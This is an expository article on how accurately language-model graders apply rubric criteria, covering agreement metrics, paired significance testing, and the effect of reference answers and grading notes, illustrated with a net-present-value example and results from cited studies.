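# Reference answers and judge reasoning in criterion-by-criterion grading by language models

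## The grading task and how its accuracy is measured

In criterion-by-criterion grading, a language model scores free-form text using a rubric, which is a list of requirements called criteria. Someone who knows the subject writes the rubric by breaking a task down into these separate requirements. The model, called the grader (or, elsewhere in the literature, the judge or the verifier), reads a response to the task and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the response meets it. Each decision is called a verdict and is usually "met" or "unmet", sometimes with levels in between.

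Verdicts add up to a score, which benchmarks use to rank models and developers also use to train them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers. They then trained another model to write research plans, with the share of criteria a plan met as part of its reward. The grader was a frozen copy of the model being trained. Rubrics can also be much longer. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with 24 investment-banking tasks whose rubrics have 67 to 128 criteria each, 2,464 in all. Nobody rereads that many verdicts after every run, so the grader's errors carry into the ranking or the reward.

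### One response, three criteria

Suppose the task describes a project that costs $1,000 today and returns $500 at the end of each of the next three years, with a discount rate of 10%. It asks for the net present value (what the future receipts are worth today, minus the cost) and for the main risk. The receipts are worth 500/1.1 + 500/1.1² + 500/1.1³, or about $1,243, so the net present value is about $243. A response gives $343 and adds a paragraph on risk. The rubric has three criteria:

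- A: "calculates the net present value correctly"
- B: "states a net present value of about $243"
- C: "explains the main risk clearly to a non-specialist"

The response fails both A and B, for the same reason, but the two criteria ask very different things of the grader. Nothing in A gives the right figure. The grader has to know how discounting works, carry out the calculation and compare its own result with the response's, and all the while it has in front of it a wrong figure that looks perfectly plausible. With B the author of the rubric has already done the sum. The grader only has to find the number in the response and decide whether 343 counts as "about 243". (Whether $250 would count is less obvious, and B leaves that open.)

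C needs no arithmetic. The grader has to decide which risk is the main one, presumably that the $500 a year fails to arrive, whether the paragraph deals with it, and whether a reader without training in finance could understand the paragraph. Two finance experts might well disagree about whether such a reader could understand it.

Real rubrics mix these kinds of criteria. Dücker and colleagues sorted their banking criteria by the check a grader has to perform. For 21.2% of them, the grader mainly had to recompute a figure from its inputs, as in A. For 16.2%, the grader mainly had to match a value against one in the brief or the source data, which is close to B. Another 5.2% involved checking required disclosures and whether qualitative claims fit the analysis, and these were the closest to C. The rest concerned layout, missing sections, labels, dates and similar details.

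### What the grader can have besides the response

In the simplest set-up, the grader receives the response and one criterion and answers only YES or NO. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, uses this set-up.

A reference answer is a response or solution that someone takes to be correct, shown to the grader alongside the response being graded. In the example, it would be a worked solution that arrives at $243 and includes a paragraph on risk. It differs from source material, which is the documents or instructions that the response had to be consistent with. The cash flows and the discount rate are source material. The grader can use them to work out the answer, but they do not contain it.

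A grading note is a short instruction on what a correct answer must contain and what may vary. For A, it might read: "The value is $243.43. Accept any rounding, but not a figure that leaves out the initial cost." For C, it might name the risk and allow any wording that avoids unexplained jargon.

The remaining addition is reasoning, which takes two forms. In prompted reasoning, the prompt includes an instruction to write out an analysis before the verdict. Alternatively, the grader can be a reasoning model, which its developers trained to produce a long internal chain of thought before answering. These models often have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much thinking they do.

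A reference answer should probably turn A into something like B, because the grader no longer has to do the sum. With reasoning, the grader still has to do the sum but has room to work it out. Neither should help much on B. On C, a reference answer might even hurt, if the grader starts to treat the reference's particular explanation as the required one. Testing these guesses requires measuring how often the verdicts are right.

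### Agreement with experts

The usual test has experts give their own verdicts on the same responses and criteria, and then compares. With two possible verdicts there are four outcomes. TP is the number of verdicts on which expert and grader both answer "met", TN the number on which both answer "unmet". FP counts the criteria that the grader accepts and the expert rejects, the errors of leniency. FN counts those that the grader rejects and the expert accepts, the errors of strictness. N is the total. Four measures of expert agreement recur in the literature:

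- Raw agreement = (TP + TN) / N
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]
- Macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]
- Cohen's kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Balanced accuracy averages the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the grader matches and the share of the expert's "unmet" verdicts that it matches. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". Each F1 score combines the share of the expert's verdicts of that type that the grader matches with the share of the grader's verdicts of that type that match the expert's. In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall share of "met" verdicts. pₑ is the product of the expert's and the grader's shares of "met" verdicts plus the product of their shares of "unmet" verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect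 agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Raw agreement is the easiest of these measures to understand and also the easiest to be misled by. If experts mark 80 of 100 criteria as met, a grader that answers "met" every time, without reading anything, agrees with them on 80. A selective grader that accepts 66 of the 80 met criteria and rejects 14 of the 20 unmet ones also agrees with them on 80.

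| | Always "met" | Selective grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 76% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

Raw agreement cannot distinguish the two. The other measures can, because the always-"met" grader catches none of the failures, and catching failures is a grader's main purpose.

The same problem occurs outside the classroom. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, experts marked 66.3% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate. The researchers therefore report F1 on the unmet class as their main figure. The effect becomes extreme when one verdict is rare. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which grades long research reports, includes negative criteria that describe faults, which are rare. Two model graders agreed on 99.0% of 25,164 such verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.39. One flagged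 262 faults and the other 151, and these figures imply that they flagged the same fault only about 80 times.

Raw agreement can also understate how well a grader distinguishes met items from unmet ones. Goel and colleagues compared their graders with a majority of human experts on whether research plans met rubric items. On plans from the model they had trained, GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts on only 39.7% of items, below the 50% expected from random guessing. But it agreed on 95.0% of the items that experts marked as unmet and 29.3% of those they marked as met, for a balanced accuracy of about 62%. It could distinguish the two to some extent, but it was far too strict for a set in which the experts accepted most items. Goel and colleagues suspect that the graders judged partial fulfilment more harshly than the experts did. Their prompt may also have contributed, since it had the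 grader fail an item for breaching any one of seven general guidelines, including cost efficiency and a well-justified rationale.

Graders can err toward leniency as well as strictness. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, most of the grader's errors were lenient. A single accuracy figure does not show which way a grader leans, so it is useful to report the rates of lenient and strict errors separately.

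It is less clear which of the better measures to prefer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for the measure in their title, and the argument starts from what benchmark scores are for. Let x be the true share of criteria that a model's responses meet. A grader that accepts a fraction TPR of the met criteria and a fraction FPR of the unmet ones will report a share of

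y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x).

If two models' true scores differ by Δx, their graded scores will differ by (TPR − FPR) × Δx. The selective grader in the table has a TPR of 0.825 and an FPR of 0.30, so two models that are really 10 points apart will come out about 5 points apart. The always-"met" grader will score them equally. The factor TPR − FPR (Youden's J in medical statistics) equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the grader with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks real differences least. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the grader that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for raw agreement. The simulated graders' error rates were drawn uniformly at random, so many were too inaccurate to use in practice, and the advantage may not be the same size for real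 graders.

The derivation also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model it grades, which they may not be.

Kappa and macro-F1 also have the drawback of depending on the mix of labels. If the selective grader's two error rates stay fixed and only the responses change, its kappa is 0.53 when experts mark half the criteria as met and 0.22 when they mark 95% as met. Its balanced accuracy stays at 76% whatever the mix. So a kappa of 0.5 on one data set and 0.3 on another need not mean that the grader did worse on the second. Collot and colleagues call correction for chance irrelevant when the truth is known. That seems right, but on a criterion like C the truth is some experts' opinion, and it matters whether the grader differs from the experts more than they differ from each other. Researchers usually use kappa to measure this. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical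 benchmark, uses macro-F1 instead, because it gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey, lists several more coefficients in use. Figures from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, and the safest comparisons are between set-ups within one paper.

A figure pooled over all criteria can also hide large differences between them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on seven criteria for replies to users with signs of psychosis, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A grader that does very well on B-type criteria and very badly on A-type ones can still have a respectable average, and nobody could tell from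 that average that the A-type criteria need a reference answer.

### Comparing two set-ups on the same verdicts

The way to tell whether adding a reference answer helps is to grade the same responses on the same criteria with and without it, then count the errors fixed (wrong without the reference, right with it) and the errors introduced (right without it, wrong with it). For example, 480 of 600 verdicts might be right before the reference is added.

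| | Right with reference | Wrong with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Right without reference | 450 | 30 |
| Wrong without reference | 54 | 66 |

The reference fixed 54 verdicts and broke 30. The net gain is 24 out of 600, or 4 points, from 80% to 84%.

McNemar's test checks whether this gain might be luck. It excludes the 516 verdicts that did not change and measures how surprising a 54 to 30 split would be if changes in either direction were equally likely. The statistic is (54 − 30)² / (54 + 30) = 6.9, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The standard error of the gain is √(84 − 24²/600) / 600, about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. The gain is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

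Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would discard information and widen the interval for the 4-point gain to about −0.3 to 8.3 points, which includes zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues for pairing in general because the same items tend to be hard for both systems, so taking the difference item by item removes that shared variation without requiring more data.

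The counts also show when an addition does harm. Thirty broken verdicts are 30 cases that the bare grader got right. If most of them involve, say, correct responses that took a different approach from the reference, the reference needs changing. A net gain of 4 points would not show this.

The effect on balanced accuracy also depends on which class the changes fall in. Suppose experts marked 480 of the 600 criteria as met and 120 as unmet. If all 54 fixes are on unmet criteria and all 30 breakages are on met ones, balanced accuracy rises by about 19 points. If all the fixes are on met criteria and all the breakages are on unmet ones, balanced accuracy falls by about 7 points, while raw agreement still rises by 4. In that second case, the reference has made the grader more lenient, which raises raw agreement because most of the criteria are met.

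The interval of 1 to 7 points assumes that the 600 verdicts are independent, which is nearly always false in rubric grading because each response usually receives several verdicts. For example, the response that gave $343 was graded on both A and B, and a grader that now detects the wrong figure will probably change both verdicts. Suppose the 600 verdicts come from 60 responses with ten criteria each. If all ten verdicts on a response always changed together, there would effectively be only 60 observations, and the interval would be about three times as wide. Even a correlation of 0.1 between changes within a response multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. This widens the interval to roughly −0.1 to 8.1 points, which includes zero, so the result is no longer significant.

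Miller gives the correction, which is a clustered standard error. Each verdict scores +1 if the change fixed it, −1 if it broke it and 0 otherwise. Each response's total is the sum of the differences between its verdicts' scores and the overall average score. To get the standard error, one squares these totals, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the number of verdicts. Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Resampling whole responses at random, instead of single verdicts, also makes the correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because several paraphrases of one question are not independent, and it cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in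 typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Verdicts that share a source of error should be resampled together. If many responses to one task are graded against the same reference answer, a flaw in that answer can affect all their verdicts, so the task is the right unit to resample. Dücker and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling tasks, which in effect treats their 2,464 criteria as 24 clusters.

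### Consistency, and how far experts agree

A grader that decides the same verdicts twice will mostly give the same results. This consistency does not show that the grader is accurate, because a grader that wrongly accepts $343 every time is also perfectly consistent.

A grader can agree with itself much more than it agrees with experts. *Rubricon* tested GPT-5 mini on more than 3,400 verdicts from ProfBench, a benchmark with expert-written criteria for professional tasks. Over eight runs, the grader's verdicts agreed with each other on 97.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.943, but its kappa with the experts was 0.581. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found its grader unanimous over five runs on 99.2% of 510 criteria, and measured agreement with people in a separate test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows that a grader can be stable and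 systematically wrong, though its evidence comes from pairwise preference judging, where the model picks the better of two responses. Two of its judges had a test-retest reliability (agreement with themselves on repeated runs) above 0.95 and still favoured a response for its position in the prompt. Inconsistency limits how accurate a grader can be, since contradictory verdicts cannot both be right, but consistency does not show that the verdicts are accurate. Agreement between two different models does not show this either, because they may share their mistakes. The same problem affects, to a lesser degree, test sets such as *RubricEval* (2026), where models helped to make the labels.

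The sensible standard for a grader's kappa is how well experts agree with one another, because where they disagree, the label the grader has to match depends partly on who gave it. Expert agreement varies considerably by field. Two bankers working independently on the criteria of Dücker and colleagues agreed on 92.1%, with a kappa of 0.82. Two human reviewers in *BLUEX v2* also reached 0.82, well above the grader's 0.64 and 0.69. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, the experts reached only 0.589, so a grader at 0.60 was on a par with them.

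A grader's measured accuracy also depends on who supplies the reference verdicts. *ClinConsensus* compared its graders with two groups of physicians, and a strict grader based on GPT-5.1 scored a macro-F1 of 0.779 against one group and 0.738 against the other. The *Rubricon* team, who were not experts in the relevant fields, graded 367 of the ProfBench criteria themselves. Their kappa with the experts was 0.281, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini on the same criteria. If the team had used their own verdicts as the standard, they would have been testing the better grader against the worse one.

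MedQADE, a German medical benchmark from July 2026, illustrates how grading accuracy is measured and the limits of that measure. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that medical students use and had five language models answer each one. Ten physicians rated the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise; all ten rated a core of 200 questions. Nine language-model graders, run at their lowest reasoning settings, then did the same task with the same instructions. Both physicians and graders saw the flashcard's answer as guidance. Each answer received a single verdict on correctness instead of being graded against a full rubric, so the task closely resembles grading criterion A with a reference answer.

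The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the consensus of ten physicians. Pairs of physicians averaged 0.612 with each other, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority of ten is steadier than one physician's judgment and therefore easier to agree with. The fair comparison measures each physician against the consensus of the other nine. This gives 0.709, with a 95% interval of 0.668 to 0.746. The grader's interval, 0.619 to 0.754, contains that entire range. Other language models agreed less with the physicians' consensus. The next best grader reached 0.616, and the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327.

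Despite high agreement, some graders favoured their own answers. Five of the graders had also supplied answers, and four of them rated their own 8 to 16 points higher than graders from other model families did. The formula of Collot and colleagues does not cover error rates that depend on whose work is being graded, and such differences could easily reorder a close ranking.

The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and on 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash, with the same option to abstain and the same instructions, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers, and so did the runner-up, GPT-5.4 Mini. The kappas do not reflect this difference, because the calculation leaves out every answer on which a rater abstained. If anything, this makes the physicians look better, since they could skip the questions they found hardest. But an abstention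 is useful because it marks a case that someone else should look at. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, so its verdicts don't show which answers need a second look.

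## When a reference answer makes the grader more accurate

A grader that never abstains also gives verdicts on questions it cannot answer. On criterion A, "calculates the net present value correctly", a grader without a reference has to do the calculation itself, and its mistakes affect the verdict. If it makes the same mistake as the response, it also gets $343 and accepts a wrong answer. If it makes a different mistake, such as treating each $500 as arriving at the start of the year, it gets about $368. It rejects the $343, but it would also reject a correct $243. If it skips the calculation, it can judge only whether the figure looks plausible.

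When the grader has a worked solution, it only has to compare two final answers. If this explanation is right, a reference should help a lot on questions the grader would have got wrong and only a little on the rest. One can test this by having the grader answer the questions itself, then comparing the questions it gets wrong with the ones it grades incorrectly.

### Questions the grader could not answer

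Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 each following March, and the task is to explain how the lease affects the 2023 accounts. The worked answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years and counts the nine months that fall in 2023, which gives an expense of $7,875. Grading a response without that answer requires knowing that the accounting standard allows this simple treatment for low-value assets, and that the $3,000 paid in 2023 is not the expense for that year.

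The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test, and collected responses to all 200 questions from six models. Three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. A response with any wrong part counted as incorrect. The professionals who wrote the finance questions labelled the responses to them. Dropping the 14% of responses without a clear majority label left 1,036 for grading one at a time.

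Five of the six models then graded with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with the human-written one. In every condition they could reason before giving a verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five runs. The table shows Cohen's kappa between these verdicts and the human labels, using figures from the revised version of April 2026. It separates the questions each grader had answered correctly as a candidate from those it had got wrong.

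| Grader | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

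Without a reference, the graders did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrong themselves. A human reference raised their kappas by 0.47 to 0.65 on these questions, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 on questions they had answered correctly. The margins of error are wide (up to ±0.14), but smaller than the difference between the two sets of questions.

The two halves of the table are harder to compare, because kappa depends on the mix of labels and the harder questions presumably drew more wrong responses. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 on questions it failed therefore does not mean that it grades those better than the ones it can answer. But the mix of labels cannot explain the near-zero kappas without a reference, since kappa on the same responses is 0.56 to 0.81 when the grader has one.

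References written by the grader itself did not give the same benefit. On questions the grader had failed, their effect ranged from a small loss to a gain of 0.13. In a pairwise version of the test, where the grader picks the correct response from two, GPT-4o's kappa on those questions fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own. One would expect this if the grader usually repeats its mistake in the reference and then treats it as the correct answer.

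Human references also let a small grader overtake a much larger one. When answering the finance questions itself, Qwen 2.5 7B got only 46% right, against GPT-4o's 68%. As a grader with human references, Qwen reached a kappa of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it could not. GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.52 and 0.13. Comparing a response with a correct solution takes much less skill than producing one, so Qwen could grade answers to questions it could not answer itself.

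### Who should write the reference

The human references may have worked because experts wrote them or because they were correct. To separate these explanations, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave all five graders its human-checked answers as references. The overall kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references and 0.46 for no reference, though the margins for the GPT-4o and human references overlap. References taken at random from other questions gave 0.50, about the same as no reference, so a reference helped little unless it answered the question being graded.

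Part of the remaining advantage for human references may come from how the responses were labelled. The labellers could see the human-written solutions, so a grader given the same solutions has the same conventions and any errors the solutions contain.

It seems, then, that a model can write the reference as long as someone competent checks it. When the researchers reviewed the GPT-4-written references supplied with the 40 MT-Bench questions, they found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. However, the comparison covers only questions that GPT-4o got right. For the others, a person or a stronger model has to supply a correct answer, and those are the questions where a grader like GPT-4o most needs a reference.

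A model's own reference creates another problem when the model also grades its own responses. A model that answers $343 is likely to write a reference that arrives at $343, and the two will match. On average, the graders accepted wrong responses more often when they had written those responses themselves. This gap was especially large when the grader had no reference or had written its own, and a human reference reduced it. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, found no significant self-preference when their graders had references, and models that had answered a question wrongly still graded it accurately. Those findings probably don't hold in general, since most of the graders that had also supplied answers in Philipp and colleagues' German medical test favoured their own, even when given the flashcard's answer.

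### The same comparison on other questions

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a wider range of questions. They drew general, logical and mathematical problems from 41 sources and kept 1,000, split equally among numerical answers, algebraic expressions, multiple choice and short text. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect response, as judged by at least two people. Guessing therefore scores 50%, and raw accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

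Eleven of the twelve graders tested scored between 5.6 and 19 points lower without the reference. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, making five times as many errors. The twelfth, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% either way and was evidently too weak even to compare two answers. With the reference, Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1%, higher than any of the twelve scored without it. The best score without the reference was 80.2%, from Qwen3-235B, which is more than a hundred times the size of Qwen3-1.7B.

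Even with a reference answer, a grader must recognize when a answer that looks different is equivalent. GPT-4o graded 94.8% of numerical answers correctly but only 87.1% of those with several values, where graders often rejected the right values for being in a different order. It graded 78.1% of equations correctly. Graders tended to reject unsimplified expressions instead of checking whether they were equivalent to the reference.

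Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong graders had split three to two when given the reference answer. Of these responses, 709 were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. Qwen3-32B scored barely higher, at 71.8%. It was one of the five graders whose disagreements selected the cases, which lowered its score, but even the best graders made errors on about 12% of the responses.

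These errors affect training. The same researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems, using different graders to supply the reward. Graders that did well on VerifyBench produced clear gains, while weak ones could leave the model worse than before training. All of these graders had references, so this part of the experiment measures the effect of accurate grading rather than the effect of having a reference.

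The studies so far show how often graders err without a reference, but less about whether they are too lenient or too strict. Kranti and Vajjala (July 2026) examined this in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first tested what each grader knew about the task, then varied whether and where the reference appeared in the prompt. Across three languages, graders without a reference tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts, though that figure is the most extreme case. A comparison with a sample of human labels showed that the reversals were generally in the right direction.

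Two other sources suggest the same, although neither grades answers against a key. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models give overall ratings to responses on 5,000 prompts, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good in isolation. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* had 14 models check model-written feedback on 366 buggy Python programs, and most of the 14 approved nearly all the feedback, whether or not it was correct. A grader that cannot find a fault apparently tends to answer "met", and it will often miss the fault on an A-type criterion if it has no reference.

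### Which criteria the finding covers

Most of these studies graded whole answers as correct or incorrect, which is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion, "the answer is correct". Rubrics can also include other kinds of criteria. None of the experiments used a full rubric with separate expert verdicts on every item, so applying the result to criterion-by-criterion grading requires further argument.

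The argument is strongest for criteria like A, whose verdict depends on a result that the criterion doesn't state. The grader must already know that result or work it out, and a reference can supply it. The result need not be a number. Questions in the data released with *No Free Labels* include how a contingent liability differs from a provision, and how two accounting standards treat impairments. Criteria such as "identifies the correct diagnosis" or "finds the bug that causes the crash" also depend on an unstated result.

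A reference answer should add almost nothing for B, which already gives the $243. If every criterion in a rubric states the expected result, a separate solution mostly repeats what the grader has already read. It is worth checking whether the criteria do this before paying experts to write reference answers.

For criteria like C, which have no single correct answer, the evidence is against using a reference. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast decision models on several sets of pairwise or best-of-several judgments. On a set about following precise instructions, one model was right 28% of the time with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist of requirements. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it gives one of many. For C, a reference could still establish which risk is the main one, but it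 doesn't help the grader judge whether a non-specialist could follow the paragraph.

In a mixed rubric, the average gain will therefore look small even if references help a lot on some criteria. In the banking rubrics of Dücker and colleagues, 21.2% of criteria mainly required recomputing a figure. If a grader without references gets, say, 30% of those figures wrong, this affects only about 6% of all verdicts, and some of those will still be right by luck. An overall improvement of three or four percentage points could mean that references fixed most of the errors they could fix.

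A full reference solution contains a lot that is irrelevant to the criterion being graded, such as the paragraph on risk when the criterion is A. The experiments graded whole answers, so they cannot show whether this extra material distracts the grader.

### Whether stronger graders will outgrow references

The models in *No Free Labels* are old. If references mainly help on questions the grader can't answer, and each generation of models can answer more of them, the need for references should shrink. This is surely true for criterion A, because current models can discount three payments themselves, and a reference will rarely change their verdict on whether an answer has done so.

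But some answers depend on information that the grader doesn't have, however capable it is. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested this using a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, and two small models as graders. Their 755 questions concern solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystalline materials, and ask for things like the median efficiency of a group of cells or the number of papers above some threshold. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct. The graders saw each response with the computed answer and a tolerance rule, with the source material that the system had retrieved, or with the question alone. The source material included up to eight passages and any database queries and results.

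| Kappa with computed labels | Computed answer | Source material | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

The 0.982 is less impressive than it looks, because the grader received the same answers and tolerance rules that produced the labels and only had to apply them. The 0.557 is more informative. A grader cannot work out a median over hundreds of papers from the question alone, or from eight passages. Opus was also very consistent in its errors, giving the same verdict on 97.3% of a sample when it regraded the responses from the question alone. Both small graders did better with the computed answer than Opus did without it.

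The retrieved material helped Opus little because it seldom contained the answer. Source material that does contain the answer can provide much of the benefit of a reference. On questions with one right answer from the HaluEval test set, the grader in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the source knowledge and 0.919 with the reference. Some of the increase from 0.852 to 0.919 is mechanical, since a correct response to these questions repeats the reference.

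Without the computed answers, Opus rejected 30.7% of correct responses and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones, so the leniency that Kranti and Vajjala found may not apply to every strong grader. But its error rates varied widely between systems. It accepted 46.6% of the wrong responses from the system that could query the database, compared with 6 to 11% for systems that only retrieved text, so it estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4% when the true figure was 52.6%. A correction that assumes one error rate for all systems would not fix this. Qwen3-14B, grading from the question alone, ranked the worst of the six systems first, even though that system had no access to any literature and was right 4.2% of the time.

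A grader can lack the information it needs even on a narrow question. When a question asked for one value from one paper, Opus accepted 35% of the wrong responses from the question alone and 30% with the retrieved passages. A paper may report a record cell, a control cell and several variants, and a plausible efficiency could belong to any of them. Some questions also depend on a convention, such as whether "highest efficiency" includes cells that stack two absorbing layers, and rubrics written by experts contain many such choices. A stronger model might notice the ambiguity, but it would still have to guess which reading the question's author intended.

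The objection is harder to answer for problems that reasoning alone can solve, and these results don't refute it. But there are two reasons not to rely on it. First, the share of questions that the grader can't answer may stay high as models improve, because benchmark authors look for questions that current models fail, and the grader is often no stronger than the model it grades. In Goel and colleagues' training set-up, the grader was a frozen copy of the model it graded. Second, a reference can replace a more expensive grader. On JudgeBench, a test of picking the correct one of two responses, 11 of the 14 decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* scored 90.3 to 93.4% with a reference, statistically indistinguishable from Opus.

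A model's general reputation does not reliably show whether it still needs references when grading. In AICET's data, a high Elo rating, which summarizes how often a model wins head-to-head comparisons, did not predict how well the model caught errors. A more useful test is to have the grader answer a sample of the benchmark's own questions and compare its answers with checked ones. If it gets nearly all of them right, references will probably change few verdicts. The questions it misses show which criteria need a reference first. Kranti and Vajjala similarly recommend grading a sample with references before trusting the grader to work without them.

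## What to write in a reference, grading note or criterion

A rubric writer can use a full reference answer, a short note or the criterion itself to give a grader a result it lacks. A note or criterion often takes less work to write than a full answer. In every case, the grader also needs instructions on how far a response may differ from the expected answer.

### Putting the answer in the criterion

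A worked solution would give the grader the correct figure for criterion A, "calculates the net present value correctly". Criterion B, "states a net present value of about $243", already includes that figure, so rewriting A as B should provide most of the benefit of a reference in a few words. This follows from the task itself, and the experiments below don't test it directly.

The rewrite changes what the grader checks. A response that reaches $243 through two errors that cancel out meets B, and so does one that shows no working. If the working matters, it needs its own criterion. B also assumes that there is only one right figure. If the task had let each response choose and defend a discount rate, the right value would be about $289 at 8% and $201 at 12%, and a fixed $243 would fail good responses. The criterion would then have to be something like "the net present value is correct for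 the chosen rate", with a short table of values for the grader.

Only half of C, "explains the main risk clearly to a non-specialist", can be handled the same way, because whether the explanation is clear remains a matter of judgment. Graders seem to disagree more about such criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model graders applied 931 criteria to reports from three AI research systems. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% for criteria about listing items or covering a topic in depth. The two graders' disagreement doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

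### Grading notes

Databricks, a data-platform company, developed grading notes to check the answers of its coding assistant. In *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge with Grading Notes* (2024), Liu, Zaharia and Datta explained that they did not use full reference answers because experts would have had to write a detailed answer to every question, and many questions had several good answers. The engineers instead wrote a sentence or two for each question. For example, one user wanted to delete all the tables in a schema, which is a named group of tables. Under the note for this question, an answer passes if it deletes the tables one by one, or if it deletes the whole schema and warns about the risks. It fails if it treats tables as views. Writing notes for about 200 questions took a few days.

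Two models then graded the assistant's answers with and without the notes. Liu and colleagues published how often each grader accepted an answer and how often it agreed with human graders. Together, these rates imply the shares of lenient and strict errors shown here, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Answers written by | Agreement, without → with notes | Lenient errors | Strict errors |
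|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | 74.7 → 96.3 | 25 → 2 | 0 → 1 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 78.8 → 93.1 | 20 → 4 | 1 → 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Llama 3 70B | 76.3 → 91.3 | 17 → 1 | 6 → 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | 77.5 → 84.4 | 18 → 3 | 5 → 13 |

Without notes, the graders did about as well as a rule that accepts everything, which would have agreed with people on 71.9% of Llama's answers and 79.4% of GPT-4o's. The notes removed most of the lenient errors in every row. But with the notes, GPT-4-Turbo was stricter than the human graders, especially on GPT-4o's answers, and put GPT-4o only 3 points ahead of Llama, while people put it 7.5 points ahead. Perhaps some answers were good in ways the notes did not mention, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

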